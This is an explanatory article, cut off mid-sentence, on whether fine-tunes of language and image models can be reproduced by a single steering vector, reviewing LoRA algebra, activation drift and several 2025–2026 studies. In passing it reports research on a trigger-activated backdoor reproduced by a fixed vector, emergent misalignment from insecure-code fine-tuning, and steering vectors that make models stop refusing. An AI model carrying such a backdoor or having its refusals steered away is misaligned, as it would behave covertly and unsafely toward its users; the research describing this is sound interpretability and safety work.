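# Fine-tunes that one steering vector cannot describe

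## What does it mean for a fine-tune to act like a steering vector?

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after its main training on a large body of text. Developers use it to give a model a skill, a manner of speaking or a set of rules. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model computes. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the values the model computes while producing an answer.

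Some fine-tuned models behave much as if training had found one steering vector and added it on every input. For example, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced a model's acquired fondness for an animal largely to a single vector. Other fine-tuned models behave in ways that no single vector reproduces. The distinction matters in practice because people can inspect one vector, subtract it and compare it with vectors they already know, but they can do very little of that with an arbitrary change to billions of weights.

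### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. A typical block contains an attention part, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, and the running total at a given position is called the residual stream. Activations are the values computed inside the model on a particular input, so they can change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same.

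A steering vector is a fixed vector added to these activations for every input. Steering replaces the residual stream h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. It is a little surprising that such a crude operation changes behaviour in an intelligible way. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats steering as a form of model adaptation, relies on a weaker version, in which approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice. It does not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer and model.

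There are two common ways to obtain a steering vector. A mean-difference vector needs no training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made one by running unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions through a fine-tuned model, averaging the residual stream over each group and subtracting one average from the other. To get a fitted vector, researchers freeze the model and train only the entries of v, either to imitate a fine-tuned model or to do well on the task itself. A fitted vector can succeed where a mean-difference vector fails, so a claim that "no steering vector works" needs to specify which kind the researchers tried.

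### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with responses, adjusting its weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, a program checks them (against the known answer to a mathematics problem, for example), and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

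Either kind of training can change all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or train only a small addition to them. The most common small addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W that it adapts and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where A and B are two thin matrices. The inner dimension of this product is called the rank, and it is the maximum number of independent directions in the correction's output. A rank-1 correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 8,000 numbers to train, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

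### What a weight change adds

Take one weight matrix W inside the model and let z be the vector that enters it. Before fine-tuning the output is Wz. Afterwards it is

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz.

A steering vector s at the same place would give Wz + s. Both expressions add a term to the old output, but s is the same for every input, while ΔWz depends on z.

Rank 1 is the simplest case. There the correction is a column b times a row a, and

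ΔWz = b(a·z).

The direction b is the same for every input, and the dot product a·z sets how much of it the model adds. This number can be zero or negative. A rank-1 LoRA is therefore a gated vector, meaning a fixed direction whose strength depends on the input. A steering vector is the special case in which the gate, a·z, has the same value for every input.

How close a gated vector comes to that special case depends on the inputs as much as on the adapter. Let a = (1, 0). On the inputs (1, 5), (1, −2) and (1, 0.3) the gate equals 1 each time, so the adapter adds exactly b each time and nobody could tell it from a steering vector. On the inputs (1, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 1) the same adapter has gate values of 1, 0 and −2. The general version of this point holds for a ΔW of any rank. Write m for the average of z over the inputs of interest. Then

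ΔWz = ΔWm + ΔW(z − m),

and the first term is a constant. Activations usually have an average well away from zero, so a weight change with no constant term of its own can still produce a constant push, and training can exploit this by aligning ΔW with whatever the inputs have in common.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) extends the comparison to a whole gated MLP, the kind most current models use. The paper finds that, for small changes, shifting the activations before the MLP and changing the MLP's weights have effects of closely matching form, except for one term, the change in the last weight matrix multiplied by the MLP's internal features. Steering after the MLP can supply that term, but steering before it cannot. In the experiments, steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04 percent of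 the parameters. However, the shift that steering adds may depend on h in this framework, and the trained steering was a small input-dependent function. Its success is compatible with a complete failure of every fixed vector, so it does not show that fine-tunes reduce to steering vectors.

### The drift and its constant share

The algebra above concerns one matrix. To describe a whole fine-tune, researchers usually compare activations directly. Run the same input x through the fine-tuned model and the base model, read the residual stream at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

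Δ(x) = h_FT(x) − h_base(x).

Adila and colleagues use this activation drift, Δ(x), as a theoretical "oracle", since adding it to the base model's activations exactly reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. An activation change can therefore always copy the fine-tune if it is allowed to differ for each input. The test is whether the same change works for every input.

The drift splits into two parts. Its average over inputs, μ, is the constant part. What remains on each input, r(x) = Δ(x) − μ, is the input-dependent part. The vector that Blank and colleagues extract from their fine-tuned models is exactly such an average, which they take over the training prompts. Because the remainders r(x) average to zero, the squared lengths add up without any cross term:

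average of ‖Δ(x)‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖r(x)‖².

Dividing ‖μ‖² by the left-hand side gives the constant share, a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a fine-tune gives three inputs the drifts (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average drift is (3, 0), with squared length 9. The individual squared lengths are 9, 10 and 10, which average to about 9.67, so the constant share is 9/9.67, or about 0.93. Now suppose a second fine-tune gives them the drifts (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0). Each has squared length 9, but they largely cancel, so the average drift is (0, 1), with squared length 1, and the constant share is 1/9, or about 0.11. The second fine-tune moves each input about as far as the first, but in no typical direction.

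μ is the fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance to the drifts, so a share of 0.93 means that the best single vector leaves 7 percent of the squared drift at that layer unexplained.

A constant share can change considerably with the inputs, layer and token positions chosen to measure it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) computes the drift separately on training prompts and evaluation prompts, and in two versions, one averaged over all prompt tokens and one at the last prompt token. It uses both because averaging draws on the whole prompt but can dilute the signal, while the last position often holds what matters most for the next token. Where in the layer the drift is measured also matters. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent of the size of the whole block's output, so drift measured at the MLP alone misses part of what fine-tuning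 did.

A small sample can also inflate the constant share. If the drifts on n inputs are unrelated, the squared length of their average is still about 1/n of the typical squared length, so ten inputs give a constant share near 0.1 by chance. A few tokens with very large drifts can dominate the result, because the formula squares lengths. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used only the last 20 tokens of each passage because the vectors their LoRA added on very early tokens sometimes spiked in size.

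### Ways to depart from one vector

In the mildest departure, every drift lies along the same line but the lengths vary, as with a gated vector. Drifts of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (6, 0) have a constant share of about 0.66, and a fixed vector of medium length would be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. If the sign varies too, the constant share can fall to exactly 0, as it does for drifts of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), even though a single direction describes both perfectly.

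Wang and colleagues took a LoRA on one layer and compared the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and found that its absolute value was almost always close to 1. This common kind of evidence is good evidence for a single direction, but it cannot establish a constant vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value discards the sign. Wang and colleagues write that the LoRA has learned to "(conditionally)" add a vector along a single direction, which allows for changes in length and sign.

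The summary vector that a researcher extracts is ambiguous in the same way. It can be the average drift or the first principal component, which is the line along which a set of drifts varies most (or, if the average is not subtracted first, the line that captures the most of their squared length). *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses principal components of the LoRA-minus-base differences at the last 20 token positions. If a direction's sign flips between inputs, the average can be near zero while the principal component still lies along that direction.

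A fine-tune can also need several directions. Training might push a model one way on medical questions and another way on requests for code, and describing that drift would take two vectors with suitable gates. The drifts (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0) also need two directions. A LoRA of rank r can write at most r directions at the matrix it modifies, but adapters on many layers can together produce more, as can the nonlinear layers that follow.

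Other changes cannot be captured by any small set of directions, even when they are simple. If ΔW is one tenth of the identity matrix, then ΔWz = 0.1z, so the model adds a tenth of each activation to itself, and the added vectors point in as many directions as the activations do. Storing many unrelated facts would be a more complicated change, but it would also add vectors in many directions, because each subject needs its own answer.

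None of these measures captures how much a drift affects the model's output. A drift can be large in directions that don't affect later layers and small in the one that changes the output, so the constant share, whether it is high or low, can't establish whether μ carries the new behaviour. Testing that requires adding the vector and observing what the model does.

### A constant push with varying effects

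An update that is the same for every input can still change a fine-tuned model's behavior differently on different inputs, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. For example, many networks contain units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Adding 1 to the input of such a unit raises its output from 2 to 3 if the input was 2, but leaves its output at 0 if the input was −3.

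Wang and colleagues found an example of this with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained one fixed vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still made the risky choice only when the trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples like those in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention query so that it matches the trigger, which has an effect only if the trigger is in the prompt. The vector did not have to contain the condition because it was already in the prompt and the frozen weights.

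Because of the same nonlinearity, a constant push does not stay constant as it passes through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors trained on reasoning tasks one layer at a time. It reports that the shift from an early-layer vector spreads out as it passes through the network and ends up nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers. A low constant share late in the model is therefore weak evidence against a one-vector account, because the drift may have been perfectly constant at the layer where the update acted.

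Researchers can also supply a condition by hand. In two tasks, Wang and colleagues taught a model about an anonymous city or function under a codename, and added the vector only at the codename's tokens. The vector is fixed, but this rule acts as a gate that multiplies it by 1 at those tokens and by 0 elsewhere. This test is easier to pass than one that adds the vector everywhere.

### Forecasting a fine-tune by projection

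If fine-tuning often moves a model along directions that already mean something, then one might predict the movement from the data, before training. Projection-based prediction attempts this for behavioural traits such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the construction of the vectors and their use for screening data, and in outline the procedure goes like this:

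1. Choose a trait and describe it in a sentence. A capable language model then writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question), one prompt in each pair to bring the trait out and one to suppress it.
2. Have the model under study answer a set of questions under both kinds of prompt. In the fuller versions, a judge model discards answers that do not match their instructions.
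3. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean of the trait-suppressing group from the mean of the trait-showing group. The result is the trait direction. There is one for each layer, and the usual choice is the layer where steering with it has the strongest effect.
4. Run each training prompt with its training response through the base model, average over the response tokens, and project the result onto the trait direction. With the direction scaled to length 1, the projection is simply a dot product.
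5. Let the base model write its own responses to the same prompts and project those in the same way.
6. Subtract the second projection from the first and average over the dataset. A positive score forecasts more of the trait after training, a negative score less of it.

The score is the average of (a(p, y) − a(p, y′))·v, where a(p, y) is the base model's average activation over the training response y to prompt p, a(p, y′) is the same quantity for the base model's own response y′, and v is the trait direction at unit length.

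Subtracting the base model's projection removes what the prompts contribute. Suppose the training responses to a set of questions about fraud have an average projection of 5.0 on a direction for malice. The base model's ordinary, harmless answers to the same questions average 4.8, because any text about fraud projects somewhat onto that direction. The score is therefore only 0.2, which means that fitting the data requires very little change along the direction.

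Published versions vary widely in effort. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses five pairs of instructions and 240 questions, for 2,400 responses per trait before filtering. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses no judge and only 120 responses, one for each combination of twelve questions, five templates and two poles. Some screening tests use a reference other than the base model's own responses. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) projects two versions of a training corpus onto eight trait directions and compares them with each other. The paper notes that such a detector measures only traits chosen in advance, so it cannot flag a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

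The score and the drift are both differences between activations, but the drift compares two models on the same text, while the score compares two texts in one model, before fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives a reason to connect the two, for a similar method. The method applies to preference training, where each example contains an accepted and a rejected response. Xiao and Aranguri argue that each example pushes the model toward the activations of the accepted response and away from those of the rejected one, so the difference between them, measured in the initial model, approximates the direction in which training will move the model.

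Xiao and Aranguri also tested whether their ranking identifies the data that contributes to a harmful behaviour. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked examples from a set of 378,341 and training again cut the behaviour from 7.6 to 2.9 percent of responses, while removing 30,000 random examples cut it only to 6.7 percent. This is causal evidence that activation differences in the initial model carry information about what training will do. But it is evidence about attribution rather than forecasting, because they built their direction from responses in which the trained model had already misbehaved, and a forecaster has no such responses.

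After training, one can check a forecast by projecting the drift itself. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this at every checkpoint, using 115 neutral prompts and seven directions taken from the model before fine-tuning. Averaging over the prompts leaves only the constant part of the drift, μ, so the change in the reading along a direction v is μ·v. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions from early in a model's main training still steer the finished chat model, which gives some reason to trust an old direction in a newer model.

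A fine-tune can be close to one vector without being close to the trait direction. A constant drift of (0, 3) has a constant share of 1 and a projection of 0 on the direction (1, 0). Real drifts can also be nearly perpendicular to the trait direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In its rank-1 LoRA trained on insecure code, the average drift had a cosine of 0.17 with the paper's misalignment direction. The squared cosine is about 0.03, so that direction accounts for about 3 percent of the average drift's squared length. That 3 percent may matter a great deal for behaviour, but a forecast along the misalignment direction leaves out the other 97 percent.

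The score also depends only on the dataset and the base model, so it is the same for a rank-1 adapter as for full fine-tuning, and the same for one pass over the data as for twenty.

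## How do researchers test whether one vector reproduces a fine-tune?

Researchers can compare the drifts on different inputs and see whether they point the same way. This describes what the fine-tune does to activations, but it involves no steering. To test behaviour, they add a fixed vector to the base model and measure how much of the fine-tune's effect appears. The vector can be the average drift or one that they train for the purpose. A convenient way to state the result is as a share of the fine-tune's gain:

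recovered share = (steered score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score).

If the base model scores 20 percent on some test, the fine-tuned model 80 percent and the steered base model 65 percent, the vector recovers 45 of the 60 points gained, or 75 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent, because a steered model can outscore the fine-tuned one. It also depends on the test. A vector may recover the whole gain on questions with one-word answers but much less of it on a task that needs a long, specific response.

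### Agreement in direction

Comparing directions takes little compute, and there is some evidence that it predicts whether the average will work as a steering vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference vectors on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The averaged vector steered more reliably where the individual activation differences agreed more closely in direction. These vectors came from contrasting prompts in one model (Llama 2 7B Chat), so the evidence applies to fine-tunes only by analogy.

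Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors is poor evidence that they affect the model differently.

### Adding the average drift

The most direct behavioural test adds the average drift to the base model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies this test to a model fine-tuned on a narrow task. Researchers multiply the average drift at each layer by a chosen strength, add it during generation, and check whether the base model misbehaves outside the narrow task. If it does, that is strong evidence that the constant part of the drift produces the misbehaviour, because nobody trained the vector to cause it.

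Steering strength also matters, because a vector that works only at many times its natural length isn't reproducing what the fine-tune does. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning benchmarks, but steering with directions extracted from the adapter gave inconclusive results. Effects became noticeable only above 50 times the normal activation size, where the model had a strong tendency to interrupt itself with "Wait". This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with a gated vector acting differently from a constant one.

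Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from the adapter's weights instead of measured drifts, which makes it easy to see where the input dependence gets lost. They multiply a LoRA by a strength s and ask how the activation at a layer changes as s rises from zero. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s·g(x),

where g(x) is the rate of change at s = 0. This approximation drops effects that grow with s² and higher powers. The added term still depends on the input x, so they replace g(x) with its average over a set of prompts.

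Researchers tested this on three small models with LoRAs for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The averaged vectors, added at one layer, produced the intended style in 42.6 percent of responses on average, compared with 78.2 percent for the merged adapters. That gap overstates the loss from averaging, because the adapters acted at every layer. The drop was smaller for bullet points, from 94.3 to 63.5 percent, than for analogies, from 74.2 to 20.2 percent. One plausible reason is that using bullet points changes most answers in much the same way, whereas an analogy has to suit its subject, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of steering only one layer.

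### Training a vector

Researchers can train a vector on the task itself or train it to imitate the fine-tuned model. If a vector trained on the task succeeds, it shows that a constant vector is enough to produce the behaviour, but fine-tuning may have worked differently. Training the vector to imitate the fine-tuned model ties it more closely to that particular fine-tune, though two models can produce the same output through different internal computations.

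Failure is harder to interpret. The vector may have failed because it was the same for every input, or only because it had so few parameters to train. Training a LoRA, whose change depends on the input, with the same number of parameters helps to separate these explanations. Input dependence probably matters if the LoRA recovers much more of the fine-tune's effect than the vector did, but if it recovers no more, input dependence did not help at that size.

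Adila and colleagues ran a comparison close to this one on language models. Besides the input-dependent steering that nearly matched full fine-tuning, they trained one constant vector per layer and, separately, one rank-1 adapter per layer, which is a gated vector. The gate makes the adapter somewhat larger than the constant vector. Averaged over six benchmarks, the constant vectors fell 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points short of full fine-tuning, depending on the model, and the gated vectors fell 0.9 to 2.8 points short.

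These averages hide differences in how much a gate helped. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Gemma 3 1B reached 74.2 percent with constant vectors, 83.1 with gated ones and 83.3 with full fine-tuning, so adding a gate closed almost the whole gap. On ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists of numbers, Qwen 3 4B reached 65.3 percent with constant vectors, 63.6 with gated ones and 77.1 with full fine-tuning. The gate didn't help there, but a rank-8 adapter reached 74.0, which suggests that this task needed more directions.

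### Three tasks on Gemma 3 12B

Wang and colleagues made the best-known case that a fine-tune can amount to one vector. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model trains on scattered observations and later answers questions about something that those observations imply but never state. Three of their tasks, all on Google's Gemma 3 12B, bear on the claim:

- **Risky or safe behaviour.** The model trains on choices between two options and always picks the risky one (or always the safe one), with no label saying which is which. The test asks the model to describe its own attitude to risk.
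- **Locations.** The model trains on distances and compass directions between known cities and an anonymous one, such as "City 12345". The test asks which city it is and then asks further facts about it.
- **Functions.** The model trains on inputs and outputs of a numerical function with a random six-letter name. The test asks for a description of the function in words and in code.

For each task, researchers trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLP's last weight matrix in a single layer. The best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for the city of Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. They compared the vectors that each of these adapters added at 40 token positions and found absolute cosines close to 1 in almost all of the 780 pairs. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, so the method did not guarantee this result.

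A gated vector would pass that comparison too, but Wang and colleagues also extracted a constant vector from the adapter. They either took the first principal component of 20 added vectors from a training example, or scaled those 20 vectors to length 1 and averaged them. To set the strength, they projected the adapter's additions onto the resulting direction and averaged over the 20 tokens. If the sign had flipped from token to token, that average would have been close to zero and the vector would have had little effect.

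On the functions task, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA at early layers, though their results varied more and generalised less well. So at least part of what this adapter learned remains without the gate. For the risk task, researchers also applied the model's output matrix directly to the averaged vector to see which words it makes more probable. The top ten for a "safe" vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Japanese. The vectors for other tasks had no such readable meaning.

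Wang and colleagues then trained vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed the LoRAs on all three tasks. They propose that the base model already represents the relevant concept, that later layers already use this representation for many purposes, and that both LoRA training and vector training find it. This would explain why a model trained on distances can also answer questions about the city's other properties.

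There are several reasons to draw a weaker conclusion than this. One is that the trained vectors for locations and functions acted only at the codename's tokens, whereas the LoRA acted at every token, so the vectors don't replicate how the adapter acts. They show that a fixed vector is enough once someone has specified where to apply it, but in these two tasks, finding where to apply it is part of the problem.

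Five training runs on the same function, differing only in their random seeds, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The vectors also had low similarity to the obvious candidate, the average activation on the real concept's name minus that on the codename, although steering with that candidate also worked at early layers. If the base model had one direction for "divide by four" and training found it, the runs should have produced similar vectors. It seems more likely that many different vectors have the same effect on later layers, as with the vectors that Braun built from different prompts. These results count against the idea that training finds one particular vector, but they are consistent with training using something already in the base model.

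The single-layer adapter is an unusual fine-tune. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to the MLPs of all layers, it got negligible test accuracy on the locations and functions tasks, probably because it overfitted the training set. For those two tasks, the vector accounts for a small adapter that generalised, but there was no successful all-layer fine-tune to compare it with. The risk task is stronger evidence because the all-layer LoRA worked there, and single-layer adapters at around layers 20 to 30 did just as well. Wang and colleagues also added the trained risk vector at the last token before the answer whatever the prompt was, so it didn't need a codename.

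### The follow-up on behavioural self-awareness

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* extends the risk experiment to other models and tasks. A model has behavioural self-awareness if it can describe a habit it learned in training, even though no training example described that habit. One model learned to make risky economic choices, and another learned to write insecure code. A third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which it tries to get its conversation partner to say a target word ("ring" or "spring") without using the word itself.

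Each score below is the proportion of responses that showed self-awareness. The principal-component vector comes from the rank-1 LoRA's activations, and the fitted vector is trained directly on the desired responses.

| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
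| Principal-component vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fitted vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The paper uses the rank-1 LoRA as its baseline. The fitted vector scores no lower than this baseline on any task, while the principal-component vector scores slightly lower on three of the four, with the largest gap on insecure code. But a rank-1 LoRA on one matrix is already a gated vector, so this comparison tests only whether the gate was necessary. The fitted vector scores lower than the rank-32 LoRA on both versions of the game, by 0.06 and 0.07.

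The follow-up also tested each task's vectors on the other task's questions. Vectors from the risk task scored only 0.18 to 0.22 on the insecure-code questions, and vectors from the code task scored only 0.10 to 0.11 on the risk questions, so not just any vector that disturbs the model can pass the tests. Cosine similarities between the two tasks' vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, which is evidence against a general "self-awareness" direction.

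Many of the questions, however, can be answered with a single word or number, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. A constant push toward "insecure" is enough to answer that one. These scores measure how the model describes its habit. Making the model write insecure code would be a different and probably harder test of the same vector.

### Eight image and video generators

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of averaged and fitted vectors so far. It studies eight public image and video generation models that other groups had tuned with reinforcement learning. The rewards included the legibility of requested text, GenEval (a check that the requested objects appear as described) and several models of human preference such as PickScore. A diffusion transformer turns random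 noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step, it uses the prompt and the noisy image to predict a velocity, which determines how the image changes next.

Meral and colleagues froze each base model and added fixed vectors to the outputs of its blocks. "One vector" is shorthand. On the image model SD3.5-M they used 188 vectors, because the vector could differ between blocks, between the text and image parts of the network, between early and late steps, and between the two passes (with and without the prompt) that the model makes at each step. It could not differ between prompts, tokens or random seeds, so it would be reasonable to expect it to fail on this task, where the words to draw are different in every prompt. The 188 vectors have 0.29 million parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning.

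The researchers made the vectors in two ways. The mean-difference vectors are the average change in each block's output between the base and tuned models. The fitted vectors come from training the steered base model to predict the same velocities as the tuned model, without using the reward. The table gives the share of the reward gain that each kind recovered.

| Base model | Reward | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
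|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, with no penalty for departing from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 (human preference) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | HPSv3 (human preference) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
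| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The fitted vectors show that a constant vector can do much to improve text and the arrangement of objects in an image. Testing only the averages would have suggested that constant vectors improve little beyond the image's general look.

Further tests on SD3.5-M show that the mean-difference vectors fail in two ways. For PickScore, they point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For text rendering, they point in the wrong direction, and stretching them raised the gain only from 0.07 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the fitted vectors. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the mean-difference vectors, the remainder kept 96 percent of the gain.

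The evidence mostly suggests that the fitted vectors earn a high reward by reproducing what the tuned model learned, rather than through a shortcut that has little to do with it. On GenEval prompts that the base model got wrong and the tuned model got right from the same starting noise, the fitted vectors succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the tuned model given different noise and 30.1 percent for the mean-difference vectors. The fitted vectors also reproduced unwanted side effects. For a given prompt, the PickScore-tuned model's images were 0.517 times as diverse as the base model's, and the steered model's were 0.522 times as diverse.

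The comparison with a LoRA of equal size favoured the constant account. Meral and colleagues ran it on seven of the eight models, training the LoRA on the same samples to imitate the same velocities. They detected no difference on six models, and on the seventh, the video model Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered only 69.7 percent of the gain. The test can detect a difference in the other direction, because the LoRA does better when supervised training has taught a generator a subject it couldn't draw before.

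Much larger adapters can imitate the tuned model slightly better. In one PickScore comparison, a LoRA with 18.8 million parameters gained 1.57 points, against 1.47 for the vectors and 1.61 for the tuned model. But the vectors' smaller gain isn't necessarily due to their being constant. When Meral and colleagues started the vectors at zero and trained only them with reinforcement learning, the vectors reached 103.6 percent of the tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6 percent on text rendering.

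Fitted vectors can also imitate some of the effect of randomized weights. Meral and colleagues replaced part of each trained LoRA with random numbers, then fitted vectors to the result. For the PickScore adapter, the vectors removed 44.0 percent of the imitation error for the randomized version and 86.5 percent for the trained one. For the text-rendering adapter, they removed 32.6 and 68.8 percent, respectively. Almost any weight change has some constant effect, so moderate imitation is weak evidence on its own, and the difference between the trained and randomized adapters is better evidence.

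These results don't show that the tuned models work by adding constants. Meral and colleagues claim only that constants are enough to produce most of the gain, and their fitted vectors did not close about 31 percent of the squared velocity gap to the text-rendering model. Their evidence covers one family of reinforcement learning methods and, for video, two models, because only two of the six they examined had clearly improved on the reward.

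### How a constant becomes specific to the prompt

A fixed vector contains no information about which words a prompt asks for, so the frozen network has to supply that information. SD3.5-M does this mostly through attention between the image and the text. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets an attention weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

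Suppose that steering shifts every text token's key by the same vector δ_key and every text token's value by δ_val, and leaves the image tokens alone. Let m be the share of its attention that an image token with query q gives to the text. Meral and colleagues show that the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ_key/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors, and that the attention output changes by

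(m′ − m)(average text value − average image value) + m′δ_val.

The shift δ_key is constant, but its effect depends on the image token's query q. For example, two image tokens might each give a fifth of their attention to the text, so that m/(1 − m) is 0.25. If the exponential factor is 3 for the first token, its ratio rises to 0.75 and its text share m to about 0.43. If the second token's query is perpendicular to δ_key, its factor is 1 and its share stays at 0.2. The first token then takes in more of the average text value, which depends on the words of the prompt. The constant shift can therefore increase the text's influence on image tokens whose queries align with it, whatever the text is.

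The real network also normalises its activations before attention, so the shifts aren't exactly equal across tokens, but interventions support the general account. When Meral and colleagues gave the image tokens the unsteered model's text keys and values, the steered model kept only 20.5 percent of its gain on text rendering and the tuned model kept 26.4 percent, so both gains depend on the text keys and values. When they gave the tuned model text keys and values from the steered model, it kept 95.2 percent of its gain. Vectors fitted for PickScore restored only 44.0 percent.

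If a vector shifts the keys of all the tokens a query can attend to by the same amount, all of that query's scores change equally and its attention weights stay the same. Meral and colleagues saw something close to this in Wan2.1, whose image tokens take in the text through a separate attention step. Adding a constant only to the input of the text keys recovered none of the gain. Steering every token of a language model also comes close to this, apart from the effects of normalisation and position encoding. But the vector can still change the queries, which changes the scores by different amounts for different tokens, and it can change the values.

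A steering vector can change which tokens a model attends to or the content that attention carries from them, and which of these matters more depends on the behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make language models refuse requests or stop refusing them. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 percent, so these vectors act mainly through the content. Wang and colleagues found signs that their backdoor vector acts mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to.

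### When the average fails and another constant works

Averaging picks a vector to match the fine-tuned activations at one layer, and in a nonlinear network that vector can fail to reproduce any of the change in output even when another constant vector reproduces it exactly. The unit that turns negative numbers into zero is again an example. Suppose it receives 2 on half of the inputs and −5 on the other half. Fine-tuning adds 1 in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second, so the unit's outputs change from 2 and 0 to 3 and 0. The average drift is zero, so the constant share is zero and adding the average does nothing. But adding 1 on every input also gives outputs of 3 and 0, because −4 still turns into zero.

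A fitting procedure can find such a vector because it works from the output, but it may also find quite different ones. Meral and colleagues fitted text-rendering vectors twice, once starting from zero and once from the mean-difference vectors. The two results had a cosine similarity of 0.33 but produced almost the same gain, 0.317 and 0.324.

Even if an averaged vector fails, another constant vector might succeed. To support the claim that no constant vector works, researchers need to train vectors at several layers and token positions, then show that an input-dependent change with the same number of parameters succeeds where those vectors fail.

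## Can one vector store new facts?

Suppose a fine-tune teaches a model the telephone numbers of 1,000 invented people. Jane Doe's number and John Smith's number are unrelated. A steering vector is the same for questions about either person, so it can't produce the difference between the answers by itself. The base model can't supply that difference either, because it has never seen either name paired with a number. The fine-tune therefore has to add a lookup that takes in a person's name and returns their number.

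### Writing a lookup into a weight matrix

A weight matrix can hold a lookup as a sum of simple pieces. Let k_i, the key, be the vector that enters the matrix when the prompt is about subject i. Let v_i, the value, be a vector that makes later layers give answer i when the matrix adds it to its output. The outer product v_i k_i^T, a column times a row, has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA. For N facts, the update is the sum

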